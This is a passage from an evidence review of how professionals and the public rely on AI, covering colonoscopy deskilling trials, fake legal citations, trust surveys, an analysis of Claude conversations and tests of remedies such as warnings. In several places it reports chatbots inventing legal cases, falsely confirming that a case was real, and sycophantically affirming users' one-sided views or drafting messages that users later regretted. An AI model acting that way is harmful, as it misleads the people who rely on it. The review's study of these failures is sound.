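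Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss an unrelated decline over time, but it also counts against a rapid loss of skill from AI. They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. Such doctors might recover quickly once the detector was permanently removed.

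### What happened when the detector was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI detector, then with one, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

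| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The detector helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%, so a modest lasting loss is still possible. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, where detectors help most. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

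The trial does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. They describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it "a reassuring signal", though three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

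### Trainees who say they decide for themselves

Many doctors already use chatbots routinely. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 doctors training in general practice in south-western Germany, held between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They mainly asked for possible diagnoses in unclear cases.

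Fourteen said that the decision remained with the doctor. One said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Yet seven, including five of those 14, described a danger of accepting plausible answers uncritically, and three of the seven acknowledged having been strongly influenced, or nearly so.

The two statements are compatible, because a doctor who makes the final decision can still be swayed by what she has read. The doctors in the trials with planted errors also had the last word, and they were swayed. A doctor's influence over the outcome also depends on when she asks. Many trainees said they first formed their own view and then used AI to check it. This protects them from being steered at the start, but the AI's agreement can give what one called "a false sense of security". In the Madrid simulation, family doctors who had not seen the assistant's suggestions often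 made the same mistake as it did, so when a chatbot agrees with a doctor, both may be wrong.

Working alone seems to strengthen the temptation to rely on AI. One trainee said that in a hospital "you just call the senior physician", whereas in a general practice there may be nobody to ask. Twelve of the 17 trainees compared AI answers with guidelines or other standard sources. Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to spot mistakes, which works only for subjects they already know. Eleven worried that using AI would weaken independent thinking.

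In 2024, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI adviser on antibiotics (*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, 2026). Most expected to keep their autonomy, but some expected deskilling or automation bias, and one said that a conflicting AI recommendation would make them uncertain. Interviews like these rely on doctors' own accounts of how they use AI, so they can't show how often doctors are swayed without noticing.

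### From a prompt to a sanction

Courts often provide a public record of how a professional came to rely on a false answer, which clinics seldom do. The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline over an injured knee. In early 2023, the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, arguing that the passenger had sued too late. When one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then to provide supporting cases, it gave him several that did not exist.

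Schwartz's colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find the cases. When the judge demanded copies, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, and the lawyers submitted the text it produced. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. He later told the court that he had not realised the program could invent cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

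Schwartz checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Six of the German trainees also mentioned questioning the AI as a way to verify its answers. A second answer from the same system can expose an inconsistency, but it can't replace opening the source. The lawyers also had plenty of feedback before Judge Castel penalised them, since the airline and the court had both questioned the cases. His decision put much of the blame on their standing by the cases after that.

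Knowing about AI's errors does not guarantee better checking. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with false quotations from real cases. When he learned the quotations were false, he filed a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. His firm had written an AI policy and trained over 200 people. The court did not penalise the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself. His mistake was harder to spot than Schwartz's because anyone who looked up the case names would have found real cases.

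Prosecutors and judges have made similar errors. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

In October 2026, a US appeals court overturned Judge Henry Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law on diversity programmes and gave the case to another judge. His orders had included fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). In 2025, Wingate had told a US senator that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an earlier order in the case, and that his office published the draft before completing its usual review.

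Relying on AI can also hurt a professional in court for reasons other than accuracy. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. An expert witness is there to give his own opinion, so it matters how much of the report came from a chatbot, even if everything in it is true.

### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

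Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller list for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

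Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The total is therefore weaker evidence about lawyers than it seems. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who submitted invented material, including lawyers, had most often used chatbots.

The total also has no denominator, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI. Even with that number, researchers could calculate several different rates, as these invented figures for one quarter show.

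| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| People draft documents with AI | 100,000 |
| The AI invents a case in the draft | 10,000 |
| The invented case is still there when they file it | 2,000 |
| A court mentions it in a decision that reaches the database | 400 |

Here the AI's error rate is 10%, the users' overreliance rate is 20% (2,000 of 10,000), and 2% of the filed documents contain an invented case. The database includes only 400 of those documents. It would include the same number if people drafted a million documents, the AI invented a case in 1% of them, users caught 96% of the errors, and courts wrote about all the rest. It leaves out people who checked their drafts and deleted the invented cases. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

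Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, although more cases may emerge as courts issue their decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The use of AI in law seems to be growing: in a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used it, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts are still as likely to notice and report invented cases, each use of AI is now less likely to put one before a judge. The count would miss a shift towards subtler errors, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument.

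Scientific papers allow a better measurement because a computer can look up every reference, not only those that somebody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. That is 0.13% of all the references checked, but these include earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher. Invented references were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. The estimate excludes any invented references that researchers removed before their papers appeared.

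### From writing to checking

Office work leaves fewer public records than court cases. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report about AI by the consultancy KPMG. But outsiders seldom see a company's internal memos, so researchers have mostly asked workers what they do.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. They described 936 tasks they had used it for, and said whether they had thought critically and how much effort that thinking took compared with working without AI. People more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

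Their descriptions also suggest that the work changes. The AI gathers information, proposes solutions and carries out tasks, while the worker verifies the information, adapts the solutions to her needs, and directs and supervises the tasks. A marketing manager who used to write a report herself may now ask for a draft, check its figures and rewrite the parts that don't sound like her company. She remains responsible for the report but no longer goes through every step that produced it.

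The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thought, and skipping a check is reasonable when an error is unlikely or too minor to justify the effort of checking. Participants also reported their confidence and their thinking from memory, and someone who accepts an answer without noticing a problem may sincerely believe that she examined it.

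Professionals can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those models are now old, so the slowdown isn't evidence about today's models, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to be careful with surveys about how people work with AI.

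The study is also one of the few to observe checking directly. When the programmers were allowed to use AI, screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. These were experts working on their own projects, and they seem to have kept exercising their own judgement. People who know less about a task, or care less about the result, may check much less.

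### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who run industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why checking a machine can be harder than doing its job. Designers consider people slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and their attention starts to slip within about half an hour. Taking over from the machine requires skill, which fades without practice, so experienced operators who only monitor may lose it. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by doing it by hand, but their successors would not. The most reliable systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

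Applied to chatbots, her argument suggests a chain of four steps. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker than for the first.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals hand drafting to the system | Court records, interviews and the survey of knowledge workers | Well supported |
| They check only part of the result | Court filings that nobody checked properly, though most of the programmers said they read every line | Partly supported |
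| Their ability to review the work weakens | One colonoscopy study suggests a loss of performance, while another found no lasting loss | Inferred for chatbots |
| They miss more of the system's errors | Inexperienced radiologists followed more wrong suggestions than very experienced ones | Inferred, since the study compared different people |

The second step matters even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a brief contains 30 citations, two of them invented, and a lawyer checks five at random. The chance that she misses both is 25/30 × 24/29, or 69%. If a better model invents only one, the chance that she misses it rises to 83%. She files fewer false citations on average, but her checks turn up errors less often, so she may check fewer citations next time.

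The third step is the most uncertain, partly because reviewing text differs from running a plant. A plant operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, while a lawyer can usually take an afternoon to read the cases. People can also learn from an AI's drafts. Ten of the German trainees said that AI helped them learn, for example by explaining complex subjects, though some of these ten also feared that they would remember less.

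Bainbridge's point about successors has been harder to test. The Polish doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and had learned to find polyps without AI. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study can show how well doctors who had used a detector from the start of their training would catch its mistakes.

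## Surveys, conversation records and lawsuits involving the public

Members of the public usually ask chatbots for advice in private, where no colleague or court is likely to catch a mistake. Researchers study their trust mainly through surveys, in which people describe their attitudes, and conversation records, which show what people typed but not what they thought or did next.

### Convenient, helpful and not very accurate

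Few Americans who get health information from chatbots consider it highly accurate. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026) describes its October 2025 survey of 5,111 US adults. Among those who got health information from chatbots, 18% called it highly accurate and 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Of people who got information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites. Chatbot users gave better ratings for convenience than for accuracy, with 48% rating chatbots highly convenient.

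These answers fit the idea that people use chatbots to save effort. They can't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because "highly accurate" doesn't correspond to a specific error rate. One person may call a source highly accurate if it is right 80% of the time, while another may require 99%.

The survey's 18% average also combines users with very different views. Among people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. These figures imply that frequent users were only about a sixth of the group, but they presumably read far more of the answers. If a frequent user asks ten health questions for every one that an occasional user asks, about a third of the answers go to somebody who considers them highly accurate, nearly twice the share of users who hold that view.

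People who already trust chatbots may use them more. Frequent use could also raise trust, either because the answers are good or because users don't notice the errors. A single survey can't separate these explanations, though interviewing the same people again a year later might help.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports more favorable views from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Among those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful and 5% found it unhelpful. These results are compatible with the low ratings for accuracy, since a patient may value a plain explanation of her lab results even if she doubts some of the details. But a reassuring answer may also seem most helpful to someone who ought to be worried.

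In the same survey, 25% of all adults said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Participants in the Oxford trial who used LLMs chose the right course of action no more often than those who didn't. If that is still true of newer models, many of the 15% are getting less help with the decision than they think.

Even the number of people who use chatbots for health depends heavily on the question.

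| What Pew asked about | When | US adults who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | October 2025 | 22% |
| Using chatbots to get medical advice | February 2026 | 20% |
| Using chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons | June 2026 | 34% |

The share of adults who used chatbots for any purpose rose only from 49% to 51% between February and June, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026). Most of the jump from 20% to 34% therefore probably comes from how the question was worded. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test may not think of this as medical advice but will say yes to a question that mentions lab results.

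The published questions from the February and June surveys don't cover how often people check a chatbot's answers. Someone who doubts chatbots but never checks their answers can therefore respond the same way as someone who checks everything, and both kinds of user were common in the experiment on chatbot warmth. The closest survey evidence comes from the West Health-Gallup Center, which found that 25% of Americans have used AI for health information or advice, mainly to supplement their care (HealthLeaders, *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits*, 2026). Over half of recent users said they used it because they preferred to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor. If they see the doctor afterwards, the doctor has a chance to correct the AI, but people who do their research first may decide they don't need the appointment.

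### Worried people who use chatbots anyway

Many Americans use chatbots while holding a low opinion of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of the 5,119 adults in the February survey used chatbots. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected a positive one. About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The contrast is sharpest among adults under 30, of whom 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society negatively, according to Search Engine Journal.

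Pessimism about AI's effect on society is weak evidence of whether someone believes what a chatbot tells them. A young illustrator, for example, may expect AI to take her job precisely because she finds it good at the work.

Kikuchi and colleagues report that in June, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help. Yet younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. The critics and the users may be different young people, or some users may think chatbots harm other lonely people but not themselves.

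People's general attitudes toward AI predict their use of it to some extent. Among adults who were more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

Distrust also keeps some people from using chatbots. In the full February results from Pew Research Center (2026), 45% of people who didn't use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, or about 23% of all adults. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about privacy (54%) were more common reasons. Surveys that ask only users about accuracy therefore leave out many of the most sceptical people. If more sceptics stopped using chatbots, average trust among the remaining users would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

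Among users, 58% thought chatbots made them better informed and 10% thought chatbots made them less informed. This is hard for people to judge, because someone who believes a false answer will also feel better informed.

### What children believe about AI

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The survey includes the most direct question about children's trust, which is whether AI can tell true things from false ones. In March 2026, 42% said it can, 35% said it can't and 23% didn't know. Common Sense Media counts "it can't" as the correct answer, and children who claimed to know a lot about how AI works were hardly more likely to give it (37%).

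The report concludes that many children "over-trust that AI will always be right and moral". The question doesn't support this, because a child can believe that AI is able to recognise falsehoods and still expect it to make mistakes. Most children in the Swedish experiment with ChatGPT and parents knew that it could make mistakes. The official answer is also debatable, because Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence is some guide to whether its answer is right. A child who ticked "probably true" therefore had some justification. Researchers could measure children's trust better by asking how many of a chatbot's next ten answers will be wrong and comparing the replies with a tested error rate.

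The survey also asked children whom they would go to first with different questions.

| Topic | A trusted adult first | A chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

Most of the remaining children would take their feelings to a friend. Children seem to distinguish between subjects, as calibrated trust requires. However, 27% of those who use AI daily would ask a chatbot first about their health, more than twice the share among children overall. The low figure for feelings contrasts with the Swedish experiment, in which younger children usually chose ChatGPT over a parent to interpret other people's behaviour. But the Swedish researchers supplied the questions, while the American children were thinking about their own problems.

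In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *How Teens Use and View AI* whether today's AI would do various tasks better or worse than people who do them for a living. For medical diagnosis, 38% said worse, 22% said better, 14% said about the same and 25% weren't sure. Teenagers were more favourable about teaching a skill, which 34% thought AI would do better and 26% worse.

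Some of the sceptics may trust AI too little, given that an LLM outperformed doctors on written emergency cases. But a teenager who hears "medical diagnosis" may picture a doctor examining a patient, which a chatbot can't do, so it is hard to say which answer is right.

Among teenagers who expected AI to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, while about one in ten mentioned misinformation or difficulty telling what is real.

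### Feelings that resemble trust

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted for the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. It covers what children did with AI and how it made them feel, but not how accurate they thought it was. Of those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. At least some of the time, 75% had felt informed, 62% had felt "reassured or proved right" and 36% had felt confused.

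Feeling proved right is a good sign only if the child was right. A sycophantic chatbot can make children feel that way even when they are wrong, and people in the sycophancy experiments trusted such a chatbot more. The survey therefore points to a situation where overtrust could grow, but it can't show how often it did.

The researchers also suggest that trust may build with familiarity. Among children who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, 9% did so from the first time they used it, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after many. Growing trust would explain this pattern, but it could also arise because a child who starts using ChatGPT for homework may have nothing personal to ask for several months.

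Survey answers about feelings are easily misreported as findings about trust. A Knight Foundation survey found that 48% of high-school students who used chatbots felt freer to speak to them than to people. This has been retold as 48% trusting AI more, but the question was about how comfortable students felt when talking, which depends largely on how they expect the listener to react. People write things in a diary that they would tell nobody, without expecting good advice from it. Similarly, 10% of the young Australian users had turned to AI because they wanted to talk without being judged, which is a reason to confide in a chatbot even if its answers are poor.

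The Knight figure of 48% is also a percentage of only the students who use chatbots, so it excludes those who avoid them, perhaps out of distrust.

### A search through 1.5 million conversations

Conversation records don't depend on how people describe themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% used the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

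The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the user actually ended up with a false belief or acted against her own values. They gave each conversation one of four ratings, from none to severe, for each type.

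| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude supports a questionable belief or leaves a misperception uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

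A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and summarised what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study common patterns without reading private conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a low rate can amount to many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

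The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. A chatbot that people used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it handled each subject the same way.

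The figures are less precise than the size of the sample suggests. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because it counts a conversation as a match if a person called it moderate and the model called it severe. Since severe cases are rare, even a small error rate could distort the count. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and if the model had wrongly rated just one conversation in 3,000 as severe, 500 of them would be mistakes. The first filter could also make the rates too low, since it discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in a test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as high-precision estimates.

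### What users asked Claude to decide

Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing too emphatically with what the user already believed or by giving exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly, and seldom by inventing facts. These distortions were most often about what another person was thinking. In some conversations about relationships, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In others it wrote complete messages for users to send, and they replied with words such as "perfect" and came back for the next one. Users rarely objected to its moral verdicts.

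These users relied on Claude for judgments it has not been shown to make reliably. Researchers can test a chatbot on tax rules or drug doses, but nobody has measured how often it correctly judges the character of a boyfriend who isn't in the conversation. A user who treats such a judgment as authoritative is therefore overtrusting Claude, even if the judgment is correct.

The study is much less informative about ordinary factual errors. If Claude gave a wrong dose in a plausible sentence, Opus 4.5 might not recognise the mistake, and the conversation would look harmless. If the user read the dose and left, the conversation would not show whether she then took the medicine or rang a pharmacist. People therefore did not necessarily trust Claude the right amount in the 95% of health conversations without moderate or severe potential.

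Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that users had adopted a false belief, and in some cases had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, though some of the cases they counted may be classification errors.

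The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user over time. They also couldn't tell whether the user had asked a friend, read another source or changed their mind before pressing "send". They could learn little about children from the records, because Claude's terms of use restrict it to adults.

We also cannot match these conversations to survey answers. A man who tells a pollster that chatbots are not very accurate may still let one write his break-up message, perhaps because he finds it hard to write. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust chatbots and then, with their permission, examine their conversations.

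### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined whether users liked such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Ratings were also above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, as we would expect if people don't notice being misled. They were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. But the researchers often identified these cases because users expressed regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

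The ratings can't show that users preferred Claude to agree with them or decide for them, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, if users disliked this behaviour at the time, the ratings should have been lower. A company that trained its model to earn more thumbs-up could therefore reinforce this behaviour.

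In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. Better models may have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

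### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can describe a single user's history in far more detail than these records do. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his distress. They also allege that the chatbot fostered his dependence on it, drew him away from his family and contributed to his death.

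OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it. No court had ruled on these disputed facts at the time.

If the full conversations become evidence, they could show how a minor's use of a chatbot changed over months, which Sharma and colleagues could not observe. They could show when he moved from homework to personal matters, how much time he spent on them and how the chatbot replied when he mentioned other people he might talk to. Family and friends could testify about what was happening outside the chat. But each side will emphasise the messages that help its case, so a few quotations in a court filing are a poor guide to the whole record.

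Surveys measure dependence much more crudely. Common Sense Media counted three possible signs: finding it hard to go a month without AI, struggling with homework without it, and sometimes feeling that it understands you better than most people do. Of the young people who used AI, 29% reported at least one sign, as did 52% of daily users. Many adults would also find it hard to go a month without a phone, so one such answer is weak evidence of harmful dependence.

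But a lawsuit can't show how common a problem is. The Raine case came to public attention because a boy died, and it contains no information about the other teenagers who confided in ChatGPT. A survey can at least estimate the share of users affected. In the Australian study by Herbert and colleagues, 5% of young users said an AI had suggested that it was the only one who really understood them, and 6% said an AI had given them harmful advice. These are the children's own accounts, and most of the experiences were presumably far less serious than those alleged in the lawsuit.

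A single case can't establish scientifically whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, because nobody can observe what would have happened to him without it. A court may still decide whether OpenAI is legally responsible by weighing the evidence about that death. Comparing many teenagers doesn't establish cause by itself either. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Heavy use might make children lonelier, or lonely children might turn to AI because they have fewer people to talk to.

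## Tests of ways to bring trust into line with reliability

It is easy to make people trust a chatbot less, but they may then reject right answers along with wrong ones. A good remedy reduces overreliance without increasing underreliance. To test this, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately, which many studies of remedies fail to do.

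*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) combines the two results by dividing the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. The ratio is (1 − *u*)/*o*, where *u* is the underreliance rate and *o* is the overreliance rate. A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Suppose they follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.33. A warning that lowers these figures to 60% and 45% leaves the ratio unchanged, so it has made people more reluctant to follow advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. A high ratio isn't enough by itself. Someone who follows 4% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has a ratio of 4 but gets almost no benefit from the assistant.

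### Warnings on every answer

The simplest remedy is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", meant to remind people to check. A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it describes, the notice did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. This is unsurprising, because the same notice appears under right and wrong answers. More specific information looks more promising. In another study in the review, people caught more errors when they had read a description of where the AI tended to fail.

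Bo and colleagues found some benefit from a general warning. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the words GPT-4o had been least sure of highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

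On the logic questions, only the reminder reliably improved the ratio. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each made people keep more of their own correct decisions when the advice was wrong, but the change in the ratio could be due to chance. On the jar task, none of the remedies improved the ratio, and leaving the answer unstated made people ignore more good advice. No remedy reliably changed accuracy on either task.

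The benefit of the reminder is doubtful. It only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Each participant also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore it. Advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36.0% to 46.1%, which left plenty of room for improvement, since people would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

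### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these interruptions, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. If people rely too much on AI because accepting its answers saves effort, making them do some of the work anyway should help.

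In the standard test, which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, not an LLM, made suggestions, and the researchers planted an error in a quarter of them. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

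When the AI was wrong, participants who had to think first chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The first group chose the right ingredient 27% of the time and the second group 8%. People without AI did so 49% of the time, so having to think first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

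Forced reflection also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the questions, the two groups with AI found the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). Because the AI was right in three quarters of the cases, these averages imply that forced reflection lowered accuracy in those cases from about 72% to 67%. That difference is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, forced reflection improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, which is a higher error rate than many current chatbots have on short factual questions.

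Participants rated the systems that made them think as more complex. Those who liked their system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily choose the wrong one. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the systems that made people think produced a reliable gain on wrong suggestions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

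### Explanations and sources

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether explanations exposed an AI's bad reasoning, as researchers had hoped, and explanations often just made the advice more persuasive. One likely reason, as the 2022 paper on effort argued, is that many explanations did not make the advice easier to check.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources in an LLM's answers. They gave 308 American adults eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered with text from GPT-4o, and half of its answers were wrong by design. The sources were links to real, relevant web pages.

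| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

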